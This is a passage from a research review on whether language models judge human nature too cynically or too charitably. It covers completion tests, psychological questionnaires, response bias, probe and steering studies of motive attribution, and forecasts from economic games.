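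Averaging over every possible order removes this bias, but it may leave little information in the result. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, the base models divided their probability almost evenly between the answers, whatever the question. On a trust question with two answers, an even split would look like an estimate that 50% of people are trusting. About a third of Americans say that most people can be trusted, so compared with them the model would look 17 points too charitable. In a country where 70% say so, it would look 20 points too cynical, although it would have made no real estimate in either case.

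Rating scales have a similar problem. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), a study of how models explain an employee's decision to report colleagues, found that a base version of Gemma gave ratings too compressed to compare with people's. Suppose a model rates every act between 3.9 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale of selfishness. It will seem harsh about acts that people rate 2 and lenient about acts they rate 6, even if it has only learned to choose numbers near the middle.

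Small changes to the end of a prompt can also make the results meaningless. Shapira and colleagues found that base models usually gave about 90% of their probability to the possible decisions when the prompt ended with the start of a structured record. That share fell below 10% when the prompt ended with "Answer:" or "I". If a model gives "accept" a 4% probability and "reject" 2%, the formula produces a 67% chance of acceptance, even though 94% of the probability went to text that was not a decision.

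Much of this evidence comes from older models. Newer base models trained on some instructions, such as Olmo 3, may handle questions better, but their answers would be weaker evidence about web text.

### A completion test for the wallet sentence

A more direct test would give base models the beginnings of stories about ordinary acts and count the different endings. The openings would have to match situations in which researchers have observed people. For the wallet experiment, "A stranger found the wallet and..." might become "A man handed the receptionist a wallet he had found in the street. It contained $13.45, a key and the owner's business cards. Over the next three months, the receptionist..." Other openings should describe situations in which people often behave badly, such as reporting the result of a private coin toss for money.

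Each opening would appear as part of a news report, a forum post and a short story. It should also appear after text that gives no clue to the genre, in case any extra text affects the ending. The researchers who studied the employee used this kind of control when they compared the effect of a sentence about a grudge with that of an equally long sentence about an armchair.

A second set of openings would state what the receptionist did but not why, as in "The receptionist emailed the owner because she..." The same study used the opening "acted this way because he wanted to" and sampled 100 completions from a tuned model for each version of its story. Researchers should probably vary the wording, since "wanted to" may encourage answers about personal wishes rather than duty.

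Coders who do not know the source or genre of a continuation would then record what the receptionist did and why. The same coders should also classify answers written by humans, because coders can disagree widely. In the study of the employee, the new coder classified 51% to 78% of answers as duty, compared with only 33% to 46% for the original researchers. If one group had coded the human answers and another the model's, this disagreement could have looked like a difference between people and the model.

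Suppose researchers sample 400 continuations in each genre, and the real reporting rate is 61%, as it was for wallets with this much money in three of the countries Cohn and colleagues studied. The counts in this table are invented.

| Genre | Emailed the owner | Did not | Unclear | Rate among clear endings | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 128 | 192 | 80 | 40% | −21 |
| Forum post | 150 | 150 | 100 | 50% | −11 |
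| Short story | 165 | 135 | 100 | 55% | −6 |

The model seems too harsh in all three genres, but its error on the short stories could be due to chance. The 95% margin for that genre is about 6 points in either direction, even if we ignore the uncertainty in the human rate.

The unclear endings are a bigger problem. If the receptionist would eventually have emailed the owner in all of them, the rates would be 52% in news reports, 63% in forum posts and 66% in short stories. Only the news rate would still be below the real rate. So the researchers would need to let the model write longer continuations until few endings were unclear.

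Now suppose that the model completes 400 sentences explaining why the receptionist emailed the owner, and that 400 people complete the same sentences. Suppose also that 60 of the model's explanations (15%) and 90 of the people's (22.5%) give a selfish motive, such as hope of a reward. A single cynicism score would hide the fact that this model predicts too few people will report a wallet but gives selfish motives for the reports less often than people do.

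With an open corpus, the researchers could also search its news stories about lost wallets and count how often the finder contacts the owner, to see how much of the 21-point error came from the text. Giving the same openings to the tuned version of the model would show how much post-training changed the rate.

Finally, researchers could vary the amount of money in the wallet to see whether the model's predicted return rate rises with the amount, as the real rate does, or falls, as the public expects.

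## What models answer when asked about human nature

Researchers have also asked models directly about human nature, usually with questionnaires that psychologists wrote for humans. The answers seem to express distrust of people on one questionnaire but disagreement with cynical beliefs on another. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tuned models, because a base model's answers depend heavily on the question's layout.

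### The Philosophies of Human Nature Scale

The psychologist Lawrence Wrightsman published the Philosophies of Human Nature Scale in 1964 to measure how people expect others to behave. As UBC Sauder's *Philosophy of Human Nature* explains, people rate 84 statements on a six-point scale, with 14 statements for each of six dimensions:

- Trustworthiness: how moral, honest and reliable people are.
- Altruism: how unselfish and sympathetic they are, and how much they care about others.
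- Independence: how well they keep to their convictions under pressure to conform.
- Strength of will and rationality: how well they understand their own motives and control what happens to them.
- Complexity: how hard they are to understand.
- Variability: how much they differ from each other and can change.

Only the first two dimensions directly concern cynicism: trustworthiness covers conduct, and altruism covers motives. Someone may think people are weak-willed conformists but kind, and calling people complex is neither flattering nor insulting. An average over all six would therefore be a poor measure of cynicism.

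Ni and colleagues adapted the scale for language models in April 2025 and found that models lack trust in humans. This could mean that models score below the scale's midpoint or that they score below the human average. If answers score from 1 to 6, the midpoint for the 14 trustworthiness statements is 49. If people averaged 55 and a model scored 52, the model would lean toward trust but be less trusting than people are. Neither comparison shows whether the model is right, since people may be wrong about each other too.

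The reliability of their other main finding, that more capable models express less trust in people, depends on how many models they compared. With ten models, for example, a correlation of −0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.89 to +0.05. Ni and colleagues report that their correlation is statistically significant, but the usual significance test assumes that the models are independent, and models often share training data and methods. Even a reliable correlation would not show that the more capable models' answers about people are correct.

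Ni and colleagues also propose a remedy called mental loop learning, in which a model repeatedly revises its values while working through invented moral scenarios. This raised trust scores more than giving the model a persona or an instruction did. But a higher score is an improvement only if the model was too distrustful before. A model that learned to agree that everyone is honest would score very high but would be no use for detecting false insurance claims.

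### Beliefs about the world

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight tuned models an 18-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing (abundant and worth exploring) and alive (events have a purpose). On average, the models scored lower than a sample of 5,171 people on all four scales, though Claude Opus 5 came close to the human average on every scale except "alive".

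Few of the items are about people. One item on the "alive" scale is "The universe needs me for something important", and a model can reject that without expressing a low opinion of people. The item closest to cynicism, on the "safe" scale, describes the world as cut-throat and competitive instead of cooperative. Another item on that scale describes most things and situations as harmless, and someone might reject it because of natural hazards such as earthquakes.

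The study also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with its tuned version. The base model scored within the human range on three scales and just below it on "enticing". The tuned model scored below the human range on "good", "safe" and "alive". Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that training a model to anticipate harm may lead it to represent the world as less safe and less good. They acknowledge that they can't tell from one pair of models which part of post-training lowered the scores.

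If the paper is right, the bleakness in tuned models' answers does not come from the web. But random answers would average 2.5 on every scale, which weakens the evidence from the base model's normal scores. The table compares 2.5 with the human range, defined as one standard deviation either side of the average, as in the paper's charts.

| Scale | Human average | Human range | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
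| Good | 3.35 | 2.62 to 4.08 | 2.5 |
| Safe | 2.88 | 1.97 to 3.79 | 2.5 |
| Enticing | 3.83 | 3.06 to 4.60 | 2.5 |
| Alive | 3.01 | 1.86 to 4.16 | 2.5 |

Random answers would fall within the human range on "safe" and "alive", and just below it on "good". The base model did a little better than this, so its answers were probably not all random, but its scores on "safe" and "alive" don't prove that it shares people's outlook. Its answers also varied more between runs than the tuned model's did.

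The tuned model's low score on "safe" is harder to dismiss. Three of the six items describe the world as safe or good and three describe it as dangerous, competitive or getting worse, so a model that gave the same answer to all six would score 2.5. The tuned model scored below 1.97, so it agreed more with the negative items than with the positive ones.

### Whether people are innately good or evil

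Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the eight models a survey of 42 questions about human nature, morality and the world. One question covers which moral inclinations are innate in humans. A model can select "good", defined as an inclination toward empathy, cooperation and care, "evil", defined as an inclination toward selfishness, aggression and disregard for others, or both. Selecting both is hardly cynical, since most people would agree that humans are capable of either. The question also doesn't measure how often people act on each inclination.

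The models' answers to this question depended on the preceding text. Adding a prompt about mindfulness and boundless care made the models less likely to select "evil". The survey has no human norms, so it can't show whether the models chose "evil" more often than people would.

All eight models gave some answers favourable to people, choosing cooperation over competition and describing life as worth affirming, but they also described political and economic systems as unfair. Other questions have no suitable answer for someone with a moderately good opinion of people. For everyday dealings, the options are that people generally get what they deserve, that exploitation and mistreatment are the norm, or that there is no pattern. None of these fits the view that people usually treat each other decently, whether or not they deserve it.

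Context also affected answers to the first questionnaire. After exchanging 60 messages with copies of themselves, models gave more favourable answers on all four scales. Telling models that they were tax accountants who help clients evade taxes lowered their scores on "good" and "safe". A brief description of an ordinary job or role had little effect.

### Advice about cynical beliefs

An older study suggests that models reject cynicism. In *ValueBench*, Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested six tuned models, including GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Llama 2, on many psychological scales, one of which measures "social cynicism". The researchers turned each statement into a request for advice instead of having the models rate it. GPT-4 Turbo then scored each reply from 0 to 10 by how far it leaned toward "yes".

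All six models discouraged social cynicism. Ren and colleagues suggest that such agreement between models may reflect human annotators' shared preferences, which would make it a result of post-training. GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers, and its relative scores were consistent with human judgments in only 80% of the cases they checked.

A model's advice to be careful or to avoid cynicism is weak evidence of how it predicts people will behave. Its rating of a statement can also conflict with its advice to a user about that statement, as an example from Ren and colleagues shows.

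The study therefore doesn't directly contradict the one by Ni and colleagues. A model could agree that many people are dishonest and still advise users to give strangers the benefit of the doubt.

### Simulated answers to trust surveys

Researchers can also ask a model to answer as a particular person and compare its answer with that person's. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) did this for the European Social Survey, using small tuned versions of Qwen and Llama. For each of 30 countries, the models received descriptions of 685 people and answered 42 questions as each of them. Three of the questions were about generalized trust, meaning whether most people can be trusted, try to be fair and are helpful.

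In the main tests with Qwen, descriptions containing only gender, age and birth year were useless for comparing countries. For a typical question, the correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and further personal details did not consistently help. Within countries, the typical correlation between the model's answers and the actual people's was no higher than 0.028.

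The model therefore seems to answer from a general impression of each country. Wang points out that this impression could come from knowledge of survey results or from national stereotypes. The model's estimates were also not very accurate. Averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries predicted a country's average better than the model did on 41 of the 42 questions.

For 11 questions, the model ranked the countries backwards. In ten of these, the numbers on the answer scale ran against the direction of the question, and the prompt didn't explain what the ends of the scale meant. Describing the ends in words largely solved the problem. The three questions about trust already had such descriptions, so they should be less prone to this error. But a researcher who used bare numbers in another trust survey could easily mistake trusting answers for cynical ones.

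These results combine all 42 questions, so they don't show whether the models overestimated or underestimated how much people trust others. Even an accurate simulation would measure only how trusting people are, not how trustworthy they are.

### Agreement with opposite statements

A model can also produce a trust score without responding to what the statements say. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each answer as

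x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, and θ is the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure. The sign k is +1 for a statement that expresses the trait and −1 for one that expresses its opposite. The response bias b is a tendency to choose higher or lower answers regardless of the statement's content.

Suppose two models rate their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. Both give 4 to "Most people would return a lost wallet", so they look equally trusting. The first model gives 2 to "Most people would keep a lost wallet", but the second gives 4 again. If F is the average answer to trusting statements and R is the average answer to distrustful ones, the estimates are

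θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m

The first model has a trust score of 4 and no bias. The second has a trust score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. The second model would look trusting on a questionnaire with only trusting statements and cynical on one with only distrustful statements.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 tuned models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with statements expressing a trait tended to agree less with statements expressing its opposite, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Models that agreed more with one kind of statement tended to agree more with its opposite too, with correlations between +0.61 and +0.81. Response bias explained 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of those between people. Five models gave the same number for every statement.

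Some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement, so this bias was not just a habit of saying yes. Each model's bias was fairly stable, so repeating the questionnaire would not remove it. Rewording the items would not remove it either if each item kept its direction. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues paraphrased their 18 items this way, scores changed by an average of only 0.15 points, which shows that the results don't depend on the exact wording but doesn't rule out response bias.

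Response bias could also explain the link that Ni and colleagues found between capability and distrust. Meyer and colleagues found less bias in proprietary models, the most capable they tested, though still more than in people. On a balanced questionnaire, a weak model that gives the same answer to every statement scores exactly at the midpoint. A stronger model that responds to the statements and leans slightly toward distrust will look less trusting, even though the weak model expressed no view. On a questionnaire with mostly trusting statements, weak models that agree with everything would look more trusting still.

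This is only a possible explanation, because Meyer and colleagues tested personality and attitudes to risk, not beliefs about human nature. Their percentages also describe differences between models, so they can't show whether models as a group trust people less than people trust each other. Meyer and colleagues did not test base models.

### Likeable answers and incoherent scales

Balancing positive and negative statements doesn't remove the bias toward likeable answers. A model with this bias will agree with "I care about others" and disagree with "I enjoy cruelty", just as a kind person would. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that post-training appears to encourage socially desirable answers.

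*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) found a similar pattern in three older GPT models. All three scored higher than people on agreeableness, and GPT-4 Turbo answered "not at all like me" to every statement about sadistic cruelty in all 401 runs. It is less clear which answer about human nature would count as likeable. "Most people are good" sounds warm and "You should be careful whom you trust" sounds responsible, so a bias toward likeable answers could favor either one.

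Peereboom and colleagues also tested whether the questionnaires measured the same traits in models as in people. When a questionnaire works, answers to statements about the same trait tend to vary together, so a person who agrees with one statement about being outgoing will usually agree with others. The answers of 365 people to a 60-item personality questionnaire formed groups that roughly matched the intended traits. Most of the groups in GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers made little sense, and one consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded statements.

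Some correlations between traits were also reversed. Honesty and humility correlated with a measure of psychopathy at −0.57 among people, but at +0.41 across repeated runs of GPT-3.5. If a model's answers to statements about trustworthiness are similarly unrelated, their sum doesn't measure how much the model trusts people. However, this study covered only personality, and it treated repeated runs of one model as if they were different people, which may not be a fair comparison.

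Questionnaires may still be useful for telling models apart. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that the answers contain stable information about each model, although they vary with the language and the answer format. A developer could therefore use a questionnaire to detect that an update has changed a model, without knowing whether the change involves trust.

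A model's answers may not describe what it does elsewhere. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, by Song, Choi and colleagues, compared questionnaire scores for eight open models with profiles based on text the models generated. It concluded that the questionnaires give a misleading picture.

### What a questionnaire score can support

A low trust score suggests that the tuned model being tested tends to give distrustful answers to the test's specific statements in its specific format. That could matter to users, since some will ask an assistant whether people are basically selfish. But it doesn't show that the model would overestimate how often people steal, or that it would write stories in which strangers keep lost wallets.

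Tuned models' answers show little about the corpus, because post-training may have made them darker, as Lopez-Sola and colleagues suspect, or kinder, as Ren and colleagues' explanation implies. To separate the effects of the corpus from those of post-training, researchers would need to give the same balanced questionnaire to many base models and their tuned versions, and check that the base models' answers differ from guesses.

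A model's agreement with a general statement also doesn't show whether it expects too little or too much of people. Someone who expects 55% of people to be honest and someone who expects 95% can both agree that most people are honest, so researchers still have to ask the model for percentages.

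## How tuned models explain and predict human conduct

Researchers can also ask a model about specific behavior instead of human nature in general. They can describe something a person did and ask why, or describe a choice and ask what most people would do. Tuned models sometimes express distrust on questionnaires, but in these tests they have mostly erred by judging people too kindly.

### A doctor who reports fraud

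In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Xiaoyan Wu and Fan Shi (2026) used a story that Franziska Brotzeller and her colleagues had written for experiments on people. Dr Schmitt, a hospital doctor, bills an insurer for treatment that patients never received, and a colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Bauer tells nobody in one version, and in the others he tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

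Participants rated twelve statements about what Dr Bauer wanted, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements covered each of four motives:

- Duty, such as wanting to do the right thing.
- Concern for others, such as wanting to help them.
- Self-interest, such as wanting to gain an advantage.
- A wish to harm, such as wanting to humiliate others or make them look bad.

The human ratings come from 125 people who read the story as a recent event on their own team and 742 who read it as something they had heard about later.

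In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had already given the story to GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered as 200 imaginary participants per version, with ages, genders and student status similar to the real participants'. Wu and Shi added Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models from 2026. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all ten tuned models rated him higher than people did on concern for others, and lower on self-interest and a wish to harm.

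The table shows the models' ratings minus people's, in points on the six-point scale.

| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models | Five earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | −0.08 to +1.36 | Within 0.4, but +0.47 to +1.21 for the newspaper | +0.37 to +2.14 |
| Concern for others | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 | +0.59 to +2.40 |
| Self-interest | −1.24 to −0.87 | −1.46 to −0.10 | −1.89 to −0.56 |
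| Wish to harm | −0.97 to −0.47 | −1.71 to −0.08 | −2.35 to −0.69 |

In the earlier study, the models' ratings of Dr Bauer's character rose and fell across the four versions much as people's did, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.95, but the reasons differed. People apparently saw his reporting of the fraud as dutiful and slightly hostile, while the models rated it as dutiful and kind. Among the 125 people who read about their own team, ratings of duty were 2.55 points higher when Dr Bauer reported the fraud than when he kept quiet. Their ratings of his concern for others did not change, and their ratings of his wish to harm rose by 0.66 points. In all five models, ratings of his concern for others rose by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, while ratings of his wish to harm changed little.

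### Reading the signal behind the rating

A model could rate malice low because it detects hardly any in the story. It could also detect malice but still rate it low, perhaps because post-training discouraged it from accusing someone who reports fraud. Wu and Shi tried to distinguish these explanations by examining the internal activity of one model, Gemma.

The researchers first wrote 70 short stories about everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. In one story, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog. Depending on the version, Tom believes in following the lease, worries about the dog, hopes to get the tenant's larger flat, or wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument. Three volunteers picked the intended motive in 98% of their judgements.

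The measurement has four steps:

1. Gemma receives a story and a statement such as "Tom wanted to harm others", and the researchers stop at the point where the model would write a number.
2. They calculate the stated rating from the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6, as R = Σ k × p(k). If the model gives 1 a probability of 0.5, 2 a probability of 0.3 and 3 a probability of 0.2, the rating is 1.7.
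3. At the same point, they record the model's internal activity and apply a probe, a simple classifier that they have trained to recognise stories with that motive.
4. They convert both readings to one scale, on which 1 is the average for stories that state the motive and 0 is the average for stories that state its opposite. They treat a wish to harm as the opposite of duty, and self-interest as the opposite of concern for others.

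The conversion is

position = (reading − average for the opposite) / (average for the motive − average for the opposite)

Suppose that Gemma's duty ratings average 2 for stories about spite and 5 for stories about duty. On a scale from 0 at the spite average to 1 at the duty average, a rating of 4 for Dr Bauer would be (4 − 2)/(5 − 2), or 0.67. If the internal signal were also 0.67 on its own such scale, the rating would match what the probe detects. If the signal were 0.9, the rating would understate the duty the probe detects, and if it were 0.3, the rating would overstate it.

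The probe could detect malice. When an extra sentence said that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the internal signal for a wish to harm rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave him a reason for resentment raised the signal by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

Wu and Shi decided in advance to base their conclusions on the versions in which Dr Bauer told the compliance department or the authorities. These are the results:

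| Motive | Compliance: signal | Compliance: rating | Authorities: signal | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and a wish to harm, the signal is weak and the rating roughly agrees with it. Gemma therefore does not seem to represent Dr Bauer as more selfish or malicious than its ratings indicate. For duty and concern for others, the ratings are about 0.5 to 0.7 higher than the signal. Wu and Shi conclude that malice is already missing from the signal, and that the model adds the extra virtue when it answers.

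The conclusion about malice is less certain than it looks. The ratings for a wish to harm were 0.12 and 0.15 below the signal. These differences were not statistically significant, but both estimates lie at the end of their 95% intervals, so Gemma's ratings may slightly understate the signal. Wu and Shi also acknowledge that the model could represent malice in a way their probe does not detect.

Another possible explanation for the extra virtue is that Gemma inferred it from the act itself. Gemma gave Dr Bauer higher duty ratings than it gave to characters explicitly described as acting from duty. But reporting medical fraud is more serious than telling a landlord about a dog, so a reader might reasonably infer a stronger sense of duty from it. The probe was trained on sentences that state a motive, so it may miss some of what a model infers from actions.

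Wu and Shi found some evidence that the two errors have different sources by changing Gemma's internal activity as it answered. They took the average difference in activity between stories about spite and stories about duty, and used it to shift the model from duty toward spite. Ratings for a wish to harm rose smoothly with the size of the shift, reaching the human level at 88% of the full difference. When they used a shift in the same direction to lower the duty ratings, those ratings barely changed until about 80% of the full difference, then fell steeply. Each shift also affected the other motives, and neither made all four match people's ratings.

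### Explanations in free text

A reader might not think of malice until a questionnaire mentions it. Brotzeller's team had also asked 201 people to explain in their own words the behavior of an insurance employee called Stephan or Stephanie. The employee learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice and either keeps quiet or reports it to the company, the regulator or a newspaper. Wu and Shi gave Gemma the same story and had it complete a sentence about the employee's motive 100 times for each version.

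Depending on the version, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with 0% to 1% of Gemma's completions. The totals were 23 of 201 people and 1 of 400 completions. When the researchers added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, 55% to 93% of Gemma's completions mentioned such a motive, compared with 0% to 7% when they added an irrelevant sentence about an armchair. Gemma can therefore give malicious motives, but it seems to need a reason in the text, while some people supply one themselves.

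Gemma attributed more virtue than people did in its ratings, but not in its free text. When the employee went to the regulator, people mentioned duty in 74% of their answers and concern for others in 54%, compared with 35% and 19% for Gemma. For reports inside the company, Gemma mentioned self-interest more often than people did (44% against 33%). The armchair sentence should have changed nothing, but for reports inside the company it raised Gemma's mentions of duty from 35% to 72% and cut mentions of self-interest from 44% to 6%. The near absence of malice is therefore the only free-text result that seems reliable.

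Even this comparison is imperfect, because the coder, also a language model, read only the first sentence of each completion. Gemma may therefore have had less room than people to mention a second, less flattering motive.

### The colleague who stays silent

Gemma's ratings for the silent Dr Bauer were lower than people's on all four motives, including duty (by 0.37 points) and concern for others (by 0.85). This suggests that tuned models don't take a kind view of people in general. If they did, they should also find kind explanations for silence, such as that Dr Bauer was protecting a friend or worrying about what would happen to the department.

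The difference is clearer in the free text. When the insurance employee kept quiet, concern for others appeared in 53% of people's answers and 13% of Gemma's completions, while self-interest appeared in 81% and 100%, respectively. Gemma's completions were harsher than people's answers about someone who said nothing, even though they hardly ever attributed malice to a whistleblower.

The other models may show a similar contrast. The 125 people in the first group rated self-interest 0.8 points lower when Dr Bauer reported the fraud than when he kept quiet. In Wu and Dreher's results, the difference was about 3 points for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. This suggests that some models infer good motives from acts they have learned to approve of and bad motives from acts they have learned to disapprove of. In any study made up mostly of good deeds, that tendency would look like a charitable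 view of people.

Dr Bauer is fictional, so nobody can check whether the models or the people were right about his motives. Many real whistleblowers may be less spiteful than observers assume, and people tend to overestimate how much self-interest drives others. But the prompts told the models to answer as a particular participant would, so the human ratings are the proper standard for their answers. A model that rated Dr Bauer more kindly than the participants did was wrong about how people judge whistleblowers.

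### Forecasts of generosity

Forecasts of behaviour are easier to check. Capraro and colleagues gave GPT-4 the instructions from 94 standard dictator games and asked it to estimate how 1,000 people in the relevant country would choose. For one $10 game, GPT-4 predicted that 200 people would keep everything, 300 would give less than half, 350 would split the money equally, 100 would give more than half and 50 would give it all. If gifts in the "less than half" and "more than half" groups were spread evenly over the possible amounts, the average gift would be $3.75, or 37.5%.

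Across the 94 games, GPT-4 predicted that people would give away 42.4% of the money on average. They gave 30.6%, so GPT-4 overestimated giving by about 12 percentage points. Its forecast was too high in 74 of the games.

In the games with full results, GPT-4 predicted that 21.6% of people would give everything, but only 8.5% did. It underestimated selfishness, predicting that 22.3% would give nothing when 34.7% did. It also underestimated ordinary fairness, predicting that 15.7% would give exactly half when 25.9% did.

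The errors were larger in versions of the game that made people less generous. When players could also take money from the other person, GPT-4 predicted that they would give on balance, but they took on balance. When players had to give everything or nothing and the instructions called giving "boosting", GPT-4 predicted that 36.8% would give, but only 5% did.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks that included simulating human players in economic games. The general-purpose models predicted average responses better than models trained specially on behavioural data, but they portrayed people as too similar to each other. For the games, the benchmark measures how far the predicted choices are from the real ones but not in which direction, so the scores do not show whether newer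 models share GPT-4's optimism.

### Rational people and kind people

A model can also idealise people by expecting them to reason better than they do. Suppose someone can choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble has an expected value of $6 (50% of $12), so a person who always maximises expected value would take it, but many people would take the $5.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared five tuned models' predictions with people's choices in 9,831 problems involving gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximise expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with those same choices. GPT-4o's predictions were a moderately good guide to what people chose, with a correlation of 0.61.

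The effect depended on whether GPT-4o reasoned before answering. When it answered immediately, the correlation between its predictions and the rational choices fell to 0.28, lower than the correlation for people's actual choices. A model that works through the problem may find the best answer and then assume that people will find it too. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

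People make a similar assumption when they interpret each other's choices. In another experiment, participants saw 47 decisions, such as someone choosing one sweet over a bag of two others, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97, and people's rankings closely matched those of a model that assumes rational choice. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share people's expectations of each other, which differ from how people act. But they did not ask people to predict the gamblers' choices, so they can't say whether the models idealised the gamblers more than people would have.

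Wu and Shi compare this result with their own because both show models idealising people. But how rationally people pursue their aims is a separate question from how kind those aims are. A thief who waits until the security camera is off is rational but dishonest, while a woman who posts a lost wallet to the wrong address is honest but careless. The gambles involve only the person choosing, so predictions about them cannot show whether a model expects people to be kind.

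The two assumptions can push a forecast in opposite directions. In a dictator game, a rational person who wants only money gives nothing. A model that predicted everyone would act this way would forecast average giving of 0%, about 31 points too low, whereas GPT-4's forecast was about 12 points too high. If models increasingly predict behavior as if people were rational and wanted only money, their forecasts could become cynical without any change in how they describe human nature.

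### A model's own play and its forecasts

Many studies have models play economic games themselves. Affonso tested 25 models in prisoner's dilemmas and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People usually cooperate about 37% of the time. The models' rates differed by developer and changed from one generation to the next. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Google's rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

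It would be a mistake to read these figures as beliefs about people. In one of the games, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both refuse. If only one refuses, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the other player cooperates. Over a single round, the average points are

cooperating: 3q

refusing: 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1

If a player expects the other to cooperate with probability q, refusing to cooperate earns it q + 1 more points on average. A player who wants only points will therefore refuse whatever q is, and a player committed to cooperation will cooperate whatever q is, so q can't be inferred from either choice. Expectations matter more over several rounds, because the other player can retaliate, but a model's disposition still affects what it does. The opponents were also other models or fixed computer strategies, not people.

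The same caution applies to gambles. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering tend to choose whatever maximises expected gains unless told otherwise. Marks and Vollberg found that GPT-5 Nano accepted 99.9% of gambles that were worth more on average than the safe option and 0.2% of those worth less. GPT-4o Mini accepted 82.9% and 53.6% respectively. But Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, while often giving the rational answer in tasks about beliefs. All of these results describe the models' own answers, and a model that gambles rationally may still know that most people do not gamble that way.

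A better study records both the model's own choice and its forecast of what people would do. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, using prisoner's dilemmas that 112 people had already played, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The table gives averages over six sets of payoffs for each game, and the last column is GPT-4o's forecast minus what people did.

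| Decision | GPT-4o's choice | GPT-4o's forecast | People's forecast | What people did | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when moving first | 97% | 53% | 33% | 30% | +23 |
| Cooperate after the other cooperates | 98% | 67% | 28% | 31% | +36 |
| Cooperate after the other refuses | 2% | 33% | 11% | 6% | +27 |
| Trust the other player with money | 97% | 59% | 42% | 44% | +15 |
| Return some of the money | 95% | 64% | 28% | 33% | +31 |
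| Offer an equal split | 96% | 61% | 50% | 51% | +10 |
| Accept the other player's offer | 92% | 63% | 83% | 91% | −28 |

GPT-4o almost always cooperated when it moved first, but expected only about half of other players to do so. Treating its own play as its forecast would have put the forecast error at 67 points instead of 23. After the other player refused to cooperate, GPT-4o played much as people did, but its forecast of their cooperation was 27 points too high. People forecast each other's choices much more accurately than GPT-4o did in every case.

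The last line is from an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get almost nothing if the other rejects the offer. GPT-4o predicted that 37% of people would reject it, but only 9% did. This looks like an exception to the model's otherwise charitable predictions, but its meaning is unclear because people may reject an unfair offer out of spite or to defend fairness at their own expense.

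Part of the error could come from a tendency to give moderate answers. All of GPT-4o's forecasts are between 33% and 67%, while people's actual rates range from 6% to 91%. This tendency could explain the 33% forecast for cooperating after a refusal, which is still below 50%. It can't explain why GPT-4o expected 64% of players to return money when 33% did, because moderation alone wouldn't push a forecast past 50%. Some excess optimism about the other player therefore remains, but the prompts did not say who that player was, so GPT-4o may not have been forecasting people specifically.

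Lu and colleagues also tested two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, which almost never cooperated and predicted little cooperation from others. This fits the possibility that training models to reason also makes their predictions about people less favorable, but two small models are not enough to establish it.

### Whether post-training explains the charity

Capraro and colleagues suggest two explanations for GPT-4's optimism. The training text may portray people too favourably, or post-training may have taught the model to be "politically correct". Wu and Dreher add that models may interpret the prompt or use the rating scale differently from people.

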